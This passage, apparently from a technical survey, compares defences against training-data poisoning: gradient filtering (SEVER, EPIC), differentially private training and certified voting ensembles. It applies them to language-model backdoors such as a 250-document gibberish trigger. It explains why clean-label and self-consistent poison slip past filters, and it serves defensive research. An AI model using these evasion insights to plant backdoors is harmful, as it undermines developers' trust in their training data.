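5. Remove the samples with the highest scores and start again.

Using a direction can expose poisoned gradients that don't stand out by length. If clean gradients vary by about 1 in each of 5,000 dimensions, their typical length is again about 71, so a poisoned gradient of length 10 is much shorter. But if 5% of the samples share that gradient, the variance along its direction is about six times the variance in any other. Each poisoned sample then scores about 100, compared with about 1 for a typical clean sample.

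If the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction and a share ε of the samples is corrupt, SEVER is also guaranteed, with a probability of at least 90%, to find parameters at which the gradient of the true average loss has a length of at most about a constant times σ√ε. This bound does not get worse as the number of parameters grows, but the proof that ordinary data meets the conditions requires more samples. When the loss is bowl-shaped, a small gradient means that the model is close to the best one. The guarantee is weaker for a neural network, where a small gradient means only that small changes to the parameters would not improve the average loss much.

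The team tested SEVER on a spam classifier trained on 4,137 emails from the energy company Enron, using 96 versions of the attack developed by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang. With 1% poison, SEVER's worst error was 7.3%, compared with worst errors of 13.4% to 20.5% for the alternatives and an error of 3% without poison. On a drug-design dataset with 10% poison, SEVER's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 without poison. The team set the strength of the models' penalty terms using clean data, which a real developer would not have.

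With 3% poison, SEVER's worst error on the spam data rose to 13.5%. The classifier already classified some poisoned emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and SEVER could detect them only after it had removed other poison and retrained. A third round of removal reduced the error to at most 7.4% in the six attacks that had caused this problem.

### Clean-label poison

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, studied clean-label attacks that make a network misclassify one chosen image. They looked for the smallest set of poisoned images that would still make the attack work. Of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, only about 8% were necessary when the network was trained from scratch, compared with about 90% when the developer reused a pretrained network and trained only its last layer.

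The necessary images did not have the highest losses. Dropping samples with high loss or low-confidence predictions removed many clean images and failed to eliminate the poison. Gradients were more informative than loss or confidence. During training, the gradients of the necessary images moved away from those of their own class, each along a different path, and became isolated from one another.

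The EPIC defence first trains the network for a while on all the data. It then picks representative samples in each class, between 10% and 30% of the data in total, and assigns each remaining sample to the representative with the most similar gradient. EPIC drops any representative that has no other samples assigned to it, continues training and repeats the process every few passes. To save computation, it compares gradients only at the network's last layer.

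| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate, without → with EPIC | Clean accuracy, without → with EPIC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-label, training from scratch | 45% → 1% | 95.0% → 90.3% |
| Backdoor with a hidden trigger, training from scratch | 78.5% → 11.6% | 94.4% → 88.3% |
| Clean-label, only the last layer trained | 86% → 1% | 94.7% → 94.8% |

So the premise can hold for clean-label poison if "fits badly" refers to gradients instead of losses. However, training from scratch with EPIC lowered accuracy by several points. A milder setting kept clean accuracy at 92.5% and still cut the success rate of the first attack to 2.3%. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could try to produce poison whose gradients form clusters. They expected this to be resource-intensive and perhaps less effective, but they did not test such an attack.

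### Rare but valid samples

Clean samples can also fit badly. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients have a gene variant that halves the dose they need, and the model has no input for the variant. A trimmed fit that drops 4% of the data may drop exactly these patients. TRIM's guarantee does not prevent this, because it does not cover every clean sample.

Shen and Sanghavi analyzed trimmed training on data that mixes several groups, each with its own linear rule. They proved that if the share of samples kept is smaller than one group's share of the data, and training starts close enough to that group's rule, the model moves toward that rule. Trimming then treats valid samples from the other groups as corruption.

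Trimmed training can discard good data because it is in the minority. One experiment used this behaviour deliberately with an image generator, mixing handwritten digits with photographs of clothing and defining the digits as clean. When digits made up 80% of the mixture, the method kept only digits by the fifth round. Nothing else was wrong with the clothing images, and a developer who wanted a model of both would have lost them.

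When Diakonikolas and colleagues added little poison to their drug-design data, all the filters they tested produced a lower error than training on the original data, apparently because the filters removed a few natural outliers. Feldman and Zhang found the opposite in image classification, where removing memorised images reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. A developer can't tell from a sample's large residual whether removing it will help or harm accuracy.

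### Poison that agrees with itself

A group of poisoned samples can also become easy to fit because they all pull the model in the same direction. In the example where TRIM converged to 670, the four values of 1000 pulled the first fit so far that the clean values had larger residuals than the poisoned ones.

In that example, poison made up 40% of the data. A backdoor needs far less, because the poisoned samples only have to determine the model's output on inputs that contain the trigger, and hardly any clean samples contain it. Once a network has learned the backdoor, the losses and gradients of the poisoned samples shrink, which makes them hard for trimming or SEVER to detect. This may be why Shen and Sanghavi's defence needed early stopping.

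Poisoned documents can produce a very small signal in the gradients. Souly and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on data that included 250 poisoned documents, or about one in 620,000 if all documents were equally long. Each poisoned gradient would have to be almost 800 times the usual standard deviation to double the variance of the gradients along one direction. SEVER's guarantee would still hold, because such a small share of the data barely affects the average loss, but a backdoor can be harmful without affecting the average loss at all.

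Trimming might do better against that attack, because gibberish is hard to predict throughout training. But tables of numbers and text in rare languages are also hard to predict, so trimming would discard many of those too. The backdoor that made Pythia switch to German would be harder to catch by trimming, because German text is predictable once the model has learned the switch.

Li and colleagues list SEVER and iterative trimming among the established defences that act during training. The computation they require is an obstacle to using either in pretraining. Shen and Sanghavi trained a new network in each of eight rounds when they tested iterative trimming on CIFAR-10 labels, and a developer can hardly repeat a large pretraining run that often. Fine-tuning takes less computation, but the full gradients of 1,000 samples for an 8-billion-parameter model contain 8 trillion numbers, so SEVER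 would need a shortcut such as using only last-layer gradients, as EPIC does.

The assumption that high-loss samples are likely to be poisoned is also weaker in fine-tuning. The model already has settled behaviour when fine-tuning begins, so the samples it fits worst may be the ones that teach it something new. In preference training, a high loss can mean that one annotator disagreed with most of the others. A trimmed loss would discard that judgement whether it came from an attacker or from an annotator with an honest minority view.

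## Limiting each sample's gradient: clipping and differential privacy

Trimmed training and SEVER only work if poisoned samples stand out from clean ones. A developer can instead limit how far any sample can move the model, which doesn't require telling the two apart. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) described in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. They designed it to keep a model from revealing private records, but hiding whether a record was in the training data also limits what a corrupted record can do.

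### One step of DP-SGD

Each training step has seven parts:

1. Draw a batch at random. Every sample has the same small chance of entering, and the expected batch size is B.
2. Calculate the gradient gᵢ of each sample in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient by dividing it by max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C), where ‖gᵢ‖ is its length. A gradient shorter than C stays as it is, while a longer one keeps its direction and shrinks to length C.
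4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every number in the sum.
6. Divide the result by B.
7. Multiply by the learning rate η and subtract the result from the parameters.

In one line,

θ_new = θ_old − (η/B) · [clip(g₁) + … + clip(g_B) + noise]

One sample can therefore move the parameters by at most ηC/B in a step. With a learning rate of 0.1, a batch of 1,000 and C = 1, this limit is 0.1 × 1/1,000 = 0.0001. Without clipping, a sample whose gradient has length 50 would move the parameters by 0.005, fifty times as far.

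This per-example clipping limits the length of a gradient but not its direction. If 250 poisoned samples fell into the same batch and their gradients all pointed the same way, they could still move the parameters by 0.025. The limit also applies only to a single step. A small shift in the parameters changes the gradients of the clean samples in later steps, and those changes can build up. Clipping alone therefore gives no useful limit on how much one sample changes the finished model, which is why DP-SGD adds noise.

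### Why clipping the whole batch is different

Developers of language models commonly clip gradients to prevent an occasional huge step from destabilising training. They usually average the gradients across the batch first, then shrink the average if it is too long. Abadi and colleagues remark that clipping after averaging is usually enough when privacy is not the goal. However, clipping the average doesn't limit one sample's share of the step.

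Suppose training clips only the average gradient of a batch of 1,000, with a threshold of 1. The clean gradients mostly cancel and contribute a vector of length 0.05 to the average. A poisoned gradient of length 50 contributes another vector of length 0.05. The average is at most 0.1 long, so clipping leaves it unchanged, and the poisoned sample can supply half of the step. A poisoned gradient of length 100,000 would contribute a vector of length 100. Clipping would then shrink the average to length 1, but nearly all of it would still come from the poisoned sample. With a learning rate of 0.1, that sample would move the parameters by about 0.1, a thousand times the limit under per-example clipping.

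### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy concerns the probabilities of the different models that random choices in training can produce. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The set S could be all the models that produce gibberish after a particular trigger. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the record would make no difference. At ε = 1, one record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. Abadi and colleagues recommend a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records.

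Clipping and noise together produce this guarantee. Adding or removing one sample changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most C, and the noise has a standard deviation of σC in every direction. With enough noise, the sum looks much the same with or without the sample. Each training step weakens the guarantee a little, so a calculation called a privacy accountant tracks the total.

The resulting ε depends on both the training and the accountant used to calculate it. For 10,000 steps with σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and batches of 1% of the data, Abadi and colleagues' accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gives 9.34 for the same training run. The reported ε is thus only an upper limit on a record's effect.

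### From one corrupted record to k

An attacker who corrupts k records turns the clean dataset D₀ into a poisoned dataset D_k. One can make the same change one record at a time, through the datasets D₁, D₂ and so on. Under pure ε-differential privacy, where δ = 0, each change multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε. After k changes,

P(outcome after training on D_k) ≤ e^(kε) · P(outcome after training on D₀)

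If δ is positive, each change also adds δ to the right-hand side and multiplies the δ terms from earlier changes by e^ε. These terms sum to δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor. For k = 250, ε = 1 gives a factor of e^250, or more than 10¹⁰⁸. This bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With ε = 0.01, the factor is e^2.5, or about 12. If clean training had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the backdoor, poisoned training would have a chance of at most about 12 in a million.

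Under the same assumption, ε determines how many poisoned records the guarantee can cover. At ε = 1, thirteen poisoned records could raise a one-in-a-million chance to at most 44%, but with fourteen the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. At ε = 8, the bound exceeds 100% with only two records.

### What counts as one record

The value of k depends on the unit that the guarantee protects. For language models, the unit could be a fixed-length sequence of tokens, a whole document, or everything from one contributor. The value also depends on what counts as one change to the dataset. Abadi and colleagues count adding or removing a record as one change, so replacing a clean record with a poisoned one counts as two.

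*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained entirely with DP-SGD. Its protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so a document of that length would span two or three sequences. Google's data preparation could also sample a document up to seven times, although it sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times, and each copy counts separately. Several very short documents may share one sequence and so count as a single unit.

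| Protected unit | k for 250 poisoned documents | Largest factor at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor, if one account posted everything | 1 | 1.01 |
| Contributor, if 250 accounts posted one document each | 250 | 12 |
| Document | 250 | 12 |
| Sequence, one copy of each document | 500–750 | 150–1,800 |
| Sequence, seven copies of each document | 3,500–5,250 | more than 10¹⁵ |

VaultGemma's actual guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence. For a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance after clean training, the group bound exceeds 1, and is therefore vacuous, at seven poisoned sequences. The bound is informative for at most six, which hold about 6,100 tokens, while the 250 documents held 420,000. At thirteen sequences, the δ term alone exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous however unlikely the behaviour was after clean training.

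Protecting contributors would suit poisoning better, because one person could then post any number of documents without raising k. But the training program would have to clip each contributor's combined gradient, and developers often don't know who wrote a web page. An attacker can also raise k by opening more accounts. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to choose the privacy unit carefully and notes that they may need to protect whole users.

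### Attacks aimed at private learners

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) turned the group bound into a statement about attacks in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. They describe the attacker's aim by a cost, which is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. If the cost is never negative and δ = 0, then

average cost after poisoning ≥ e^(−kε) · average cost without poisoning

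The attacker has to corrupt at least ln(τ)/ε records to reduce the cost by a factor of τ, so halving it at ε = 0.1 takes at least seven records. The guarantee is weaker when δ is positive, and corrupting a finite number of records may then be enough to bring the cost to zero.

Ma and colleagues also designed and tested attacks against private learners. The attacker knew the training data and the learning method but not the random noise the learner would draw. The learners were small linear models that added noise to either the loss function or the finished parameters instead of using DP-SGD.

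One of the datasets described 310 orthopaedic patients, and the attack tried to make the model classify ten similar patients with abnormal vertebrae as normal. At ε = 0.1, poisoning up to 100 records pushed the average loss on the attacker's labels below 0.69, the value for a model that gives both answers equal probability. In another test, with ε = 1, poisoning 100 of 1,598 records made a model rate one of the worst wines much more highly.

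The attacks became stronger as k or ε increased, as the theorem predicts, but they generally did less damage than it allows. With 100 records and ε = 0.1, the theorem allows the cost to fall by a factor of about 22,000. Ma and colleagues give two possible reasons for the gap: the bound does not account for how the particular learner works, and their attacks may not have been the strongest possible.

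### What clipping alone stopped

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) asked whether the parts of DP-SGD could stop known attacks even at settings that give no meaningful privacy guarantee. They had found that poisoned gradients are often longer than clean ones and point in different directions. They called any method that reduces these differences "gradient shaping" and tested DP-SGD as an example, first with clipping alone and then with noise.

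| Attack | Without clipping | With clipping alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random label flips, clothing images | 2.8% loss of accuracy | 1.1% loss of accuracy |
| Attack from *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, same images | 17.8% loss of accuracy | 21.7% loss of accuracy at C = 2 |
| One clean-label sample, purchase records | 47% attack success | 9% attack success |
| One clean-label sample, CIFAR-10 images | 50% attack success | 21% attack success |

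Accuracy losses are relative to a model trained on clean data, and in the first two rows the attacker added 40 poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones. Clipping worked best against a single clean-label poisoned sample that the attacker added while the developer was retraining an existing model. The model already fits the clean data by then, so the clean samples' gradients are short and clipping can easily limit the poisoned sample's longer gradient. On CIFAR-10, however, the clipping threshold needed to stop the attack also reduced the model's accuracy by 48%. Adding noise gave about the same protection and reduced accuracy by 15%.

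In the attack that clipping failed to stop, the 4,320 poisoned images were 3,970 copies of one coat and 350 copies of two dresses. That many identical samples can control training even if each has a small gradient. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic, and a filter for duplicates would catch this version of it.

Clipping also failed once the attacker could use several clean-label samples. On the purchase records, the attack success rate stayed above 94% at every threshold. Tightening the threshold from 8 to 0.1 only raised the average number of samples needed from 1.1 to 5.4. Strong noise cut the attack's success rate to 7%, but the model lost about 75% of its accuracy.

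Hong and colleagues examined the gradients of a simple image backdoor but did not test clipping against it. The backdoor's gradients were unusually large early in retraining but became less so as the network learned the trigger. Clipping would therefore have the most effect before the backdoor had formed.

### Why measured protection exceeds the proof

The group bound has to hold for every dataset, every attack and every outcome of training, while an experiment tests a few attacks on a few datasets. The bound is also loose because it applies the worst case for one record k times.

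A rough calculation with VaultGemma's settings illustrates how loose the bound can be. The corpus holds 13 trillion tokens, so a sequence enters about four of the 100,000 batches. Over all of training, it can add at most about 4C to the summed gradients in any direction. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.61C per step, and because independent noise partly cancels, it accumulates to about 0.61 × √100,000 ≈ 190C in that direction. Thirteen poisoned sequences with gradients in the same direction would add about 53C, still well within the noise, although the bound no longer gives any protection. Five hundred would add about 2,000C, more than ten times the noise. This suggests why a model could resist more poison than the bound covers and still be open to an attack with 250 documents, but it doesn't prove that small groups are safe.

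The proven protection holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, but the additional protection seen in experiments is not guaranteed to. With clipping alone, the additional protection disappeared when the attacker made the simplest adaptation, using more poisoned samples. For learners that add noise, Ma and colleagues found that their strongest attack was usually one that took the noise into account, so tests with ordinary attacks can overstate the protection. Even that attack did less damage than the bound allows in most tests, but these tests used small linear models, and a better attack might have come closer to the bound.

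*Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing how defences interact, reports one encouraging result for a larger model. DP-SGD at ε = 1 suppressed a backdoor in a 3-billion-parameter language model when there were few poisoned samples. It reduced accuracy by less than eight percentage points, but the protection weakened as the number of poisoned samples grew. Earlier studies that *Amulet* cites disagree. One found that private models can be more vulnerable than ordinary ones, because privacy and poisoning reduce accuracy on the same records. Another attributed the benefit to clipping alone, at values of ε too large to give a meaningful guarantee. Those studies used simple models or small networks, so they don't establish whether DP-SGD protects language models.

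### The cost for language models

VaultGemma is the clearest example of how much performance a model loses when it is pretrained with differential privacy. Google compared it with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test, score in % | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
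| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | — |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Some of the gap probably comes from Gemma 3's newer training recipe, since VaultGemma uses the recipe and data of Gemma 2. But the gap is largest on TriviaQA, which is expected if private training suppresses facts that few documents mention. Google also checked about a million training samples and found no sign that VaultGemma had memorised any of them, whereas every ordinary Gemma model had memorised some. *VaultGemma* reports no tests of poisoning.

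Private training needs very large batches because the noise added to the gradient sum stays constant as the number of clean gradients grows. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences, which Google shortened to make such large batches practical. Over 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of its size would need only 20 billion. Developers often train small non-private models on far more tokens than that, so the real difference in compute is smaller, though probably still large.

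McKenna and colleagues measured the trade-off in models of up to 778 million parameters that predict hidden words in a text. With a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best model size was about 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without it. Beyond a certain point, extra compute barely helped unless the developer also had more data or accepted a larger ε. They estimate that training a 1-billion-parameter model well could take data from a billion people, about 10²³ operations and an ε of around 10, which is a thousand times the 0.01 that gave a useful bound for 250 records.

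Clipping itself may add little to the time and memory needed for training. McKenna and colleagues calculate that clipping and noise require few operations compared with the rest of training, and that software can process the separate gradients in parallel without memory use growing in proportion to the batch. But *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the method needs much more memory and time than ordinary training. In fine-tuning tests on models that write code, *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that training with differential privacy took longer and used more energy, but the differences were not statistically significant. The test included only a handful of models, so it could easily have missed a moderate increase. The overhead probably depends a lot on the software and hardware.

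Private fine-tuning takes less compute than private pretraining, but it also makes models less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia articles and 355 Wikipedia articles about science and AI that were newer than its pretraining data. They had it write articles on those science and AI subjects and used another language model to check its claims. On AI topics, which were mostly new to GPT-J, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model that had never seen the articles scored 32.9%, so the ε = 8 model showed no sign of having learned anything useful about these subjects. Human raters also found more unsupported claims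 in the private model's articles.

In further tests, Ramesh and colleagues varied how often a fact appeared in the training data. A private model learned a fact only if it appeared several times, and at stricter privacy settings it failed to learn even the most frequent facts they tried. This helps against a false claim planted once or twice, but a model can learn a repeated false claim the same way it learns a repeated fact. The private models also tended to make up statements instead of leaving out the facts they had not learned.

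Private fine-tuning limits only the influence of the fine-tuning data. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant change in GPT-J's pretrained knowledge, so a backdoor planted in pretraining might well survive too.

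## Voting among models trained on separate data

DP-SGD limits each sample's effect on a single model. A developer can instead split the training data among many models and have them vote, so each poisoned sample affects only one model. The developer can then use the vote counts to prove how much poison a prediction can withstand.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same if at most a stated number of training samples are corrupted. The number varies by input, so a model that reads traffic signs might have a certificate of 20 for one photograph and 2 for another. The proof covers every way of corrupting that many samples, including clean-label poison and attacks nobody has invented yet, and it holds even if the attacker knows the data and the training program.

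The developer can calculate a certificate even if the training data is poisoned. Suppose the certificate for a prediction is 11 and the attacker has inserted ten samples. The clean dataset is ten changes away from the poisoned one, so training on the clean data would have given the same prediction. But the developer can't tell from the certificate how many samples the attacker inserted, and still has to guess whether 11 is enough.

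Voting certificates also apply to backdoors, because the developer can count the votes on any input, with or without a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not be able to fool a model trained on clean data. A sticker that hides most of a traffic sign, for example, might fool such a model.

A wrong prediction can have a large certificate, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and whose certificates are at least a given size. A certificate does not protect against tampering with the finished model or against poison in data that the count leaves out.

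### Deep Partition Aggregation

The standard voting method is Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced in a paper of the same name. It has four steps:

1. Calculate a hash of each training sample, a number that depends only on the sample's content. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. Divide the hash by k, the number of models, and use the remainder to assign the sample to one of k parts.
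3. Train one model on each part.
4. Run all k models on a new input and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one with the lower number in the list of classes.

Inserting or deleting a sample changes one part and therefore at most one vote. This would fail if the developer assigned samples to parts in rotation, because one extra sample at the start would move every later sample to a different part. Training also has to be repeatable, so that a model changes only if its part does. Levine and Feizi sort the samples in each part and fix each model's random seed. They use a different seed for each model, which makes the models' mistakes less alike and the vote more accurate.

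The certificate follows from the vote count. Let n₁ be the votes for the winner and n₂ the votes for the runner-up. At worst, each corrupted sample moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After r changes the count is n₁ − r to n₂ + r, so

certified number = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 0 if the winner would win a tie and 1 if it would lose one.

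Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 11, with the other four votes spread among other classes. After 11 corrupted insertions, the count is at worst 24 to 22, so the winner still leads. A twelfth could tie the vote at 23 to 23. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so the certificate is 12 if that class is the original winner and 11 otherwise.

Altering a sample can affect two models, whereas inserting one affects only one. The alteration may change the sample's hash, which removes the original from one part of the training data and places the new version in another. Levine and Feizi therefore count an alteration as a deletion plus an insertion, so a certificate that covers 11 insertions or deletions covers only five alterations.

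Voting protects much better against an attacker who can change only labels. Levine and Feizi assign each training image to a part without using its label, so a changed label affects only one model. Every model also learns from all the images without their labels. On CIFAR-10, a vote of 1,000 such models had an accuracy of 89%, and the predictions for half of the test images were guaranteed to stay the same if an attacker changed up to 392 labels.

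### More models, less data for each

The results against attackers who can insert or delete whole samples depended heavily on the task. Levine and Feizi used three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes).

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
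| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Even a unanimous vote of k models can tolerate at most k/2 changes to the training data. Adding models raises that limit but leaves each model with less data. The tradeoff is worthwhile on MNIST, where a vote of 3,000 models is right 93% of the time even though each model is trained on about 20 digits and gets half of the test images wrong. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 made the vote less accurate and lowered the typical certificate, because weaker models disagree more.

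### Bagging and Finite Aggregation

Bagging, a much older method, trains each model on a random subsample of the data. A sample can appear in several subsamples, so one poisoned sample may affect several models. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that the vote still has a certificate, because most subsamples contain no poison.

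Suppose each model learns from m samples drawn from a dataset of n, and the attacker alters r of the n. A subsample avoids all the altered ones with probability (1 − r/n)^m. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the prediction is safe if

2 · [1 − (1 − r/n)^m] < p₁ − p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that a model trained on a random subsample votes for the winner and for the runner-up. For MNIST, with 60,000 images, subsamples of 100 and 100 altered images, about 85% of the subsamples contain no altered image. The left side comes to 0.31, so the winner needs a lead of at least 31 percentage points.

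Training a model on every possible subsample is infeasible, so Jia and colleagues estimated p₁ and p₂ from 1,000 models. Their certificates are therefore statistical, with at most a 0.1% chance that at least one certificate in the test set is wrong. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) object that this limit applies to a test set of fixed size, while a deployed model keeps receiving new inputs, so the risk of a wrong certificate grows.

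Published results do not clearly show whether bagging or DPA certifies higher accuracy. With 100 altered images on MNIST, bagging had a certified accuracy of 91.1%. Under DPA's definition, these are 200 changes, and DPA with 1,200 models had a certified accuracy of 86.5% at that number. On CIFAR-10, however, Wang and colleagues report more than 46% for DPA and less than 40% for bagging at ten poisoned samples. Neither comparison is exact, because the two methods define a change differently and the experiments used different networks.

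Jia and colleagues also compared bagging with differential privacy. They trained classifiers to tell 1s from 7s and allowed 50 poisoned samples. Bagging had a certified accuracy of almost 97%, while DP-SGD's guarantee at ε = 0.3 certified nothing.

Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation reuses samples in a fixed pattern instead of at random. The developer splits the data into k × d small parts and trains k × d models, using each part to train d of them. Each model still learns from 1/k of the data, and each sample still reaches 1/k of the models.

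The gain comes from a less pessimistic count of the votes that poison can change. DPA has to assume that every poisoned sample takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up. In Finite Aggregation, a poisoned sample reaches d models that have already voted, and usually some of them voted for a class other than the winner. Suppose a part goes to 16 models, of which ten voted for the winner, three for the runner-up and three for other classes. Poison in that part can narrow the gap between the winner and the runner-up by two votes for each of the ten, by one for each of the three that chose other classes, and by none for the three that already chose the runner-up. The total is 23 votes, compared with 32 under DPA's assumption.

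| Dataset | Models, DPA → Finite Aggregation | Changes | Certified accuracy, DPA → Finite Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 → 38,400 | 100 | 92.1% → 93.0% |
| MNIST | 1,200 → 38,400 | 300 | 77.1% → 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 → 1,600 | 10 | 46.4% → 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 → 4,000 | 20 | 34.0% → 37.6% |
| GTSRB | 50 → 1,600 | 10 | 74.2% → 76.3% |
| GTSRB | 100 → 3,200 | 15 | 30.2% → 35.0% |

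Accuracy on clean data barely changed. But a gain of one to five percentage points required 16 or 32 times as many models, which isn't worthwhile unless the models are very small.

All these figures are calculated as if the attacker could choose new poison for every test image, but a real attacker poisons the dataset once. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many predictions one set of poisoned samples could change at the same time. Certifying predictions together in this way can give a much higher figure than certifying them separately. If an attacker can flip either of two predictions but not both, certifying them separately gives 0% and certifying them together gives 50%. Wang and colleagues found a small difference on CIFAR-10 with a single change and 50 models, where certifying separately gave 67.9% and certifying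 together gave 68.8%.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi argue that no defence can tolerate much more poison than voting does. They conjecture that if the best possible learner needs n clean samples to get a prediction right, then no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned samples in a dataset of N, where the constant does not depend on N or n.

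The reasoning resembles Kearns and Li's proof, which also uses two situations that look the same to the learner. Suppose two tasks call for different answers to some question, but their data differ in only one sample out of 1,000. A learner needs roughly 1,000 clean samples before it is likely to see one that distinguishes the tasks. If the dataset has a million samples, an attacker can make one task look like the other by changing 1,000 of them, which is N/n, the size of the dataset divided by the number of clean samples the learner needs.

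Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified kinds of task but not in general. In one, the learner has to memorise m unrelated facts that are all equally common. It needs on the order of m samples to have a good chance of seeing any particular fact, so the conjecture allows about N/m poisoned samples, which is the number of samples that mention the fact. If a fact appears in only one document, as in the village bridges example, almost any amount of poison can corrupt what the model learns about it, whatever the training method.

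If the conjecture is true, DPA is close to the best possible defence. A developer can split N samples into N/n parts of n samples each and train a model on each part. If the models agree reasonably well, their vote tolerates some fixed fraction of N/n changes. To certify against more changes, the developer needs a learner that requires less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training DPA's models on more varied distortions of the same images. The new models needed about half as much data for the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on GTSRB. At similar accuracy, the number of changes DPA could tolerate doubled on CIFAR-10 and tripled on GTSRB.

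### Limiting when the poison entered

A developer may know better when an attack could have started than how many samples it involved. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) describes certificates for that situation. The voting models are trained on data from different periods. One theorem covers attacks that began at most τ periods ago (bounded earliness), and the other covers attacks that lasted at most τ periods (bounded duration). Neither theorem assumes a limit on the number of poisoned samples.

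In the simplest case, a developer trains one model on each month's data for two years, and the 24 models vote 17 to 7 for a prediction. If an attack began four months ago, it can have changed only the last four votes. Even if it switched all four to the winning side, the vote without the attack would have been 13 to 11, and the prediction would be the same. If the attack began five months ago, the vote without it could have been a 12 to 12 tie. For an attack of limited duration, the developer repeats this check for every run of consecutive months of that length and uses the worst result.

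These certificates work well against a sudden flood of planted text, since 10 million documents published in one month count the same as ten documents published in that month. But they require correct dates, because an attacker who can backdate documents could get planted text into the training data of every model in the vote.

### The 250 documents

DPA needs a margin of 500 votes to tolerate the 250 poisoned documents in the largest pretraining run of Souly and colleagues. The vote would have to be unanimous with exactly 500 models, while 750 to 250 would be enough with 1,000. In both cases, the original winner would also have to win ties.

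Each of the 1,000 models would then train on about 260 million of the run's 260 billion tokens. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for 13 million parameters, about one forty-sixth the size of the smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained. The developer could give every model 13 billion parameters, as in the original run, for roughly the same total training compute, because each token still passes through only one model. But those models would be badly undertrained, and the developer would have to run all 1,000 to produce each token of an answer.

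The Lethal Dose Conjecture implies that other defences share this weakness with DPA. The run has roughly 155 million documents, which is 620,000 for each of 250 poisoned documents. By the conjecture, any defence that tolerates that many poisoned documents can protect only predictions that a learner could get right from about 620,000 clean documents, or around a billion tokens, up to a constant factor.

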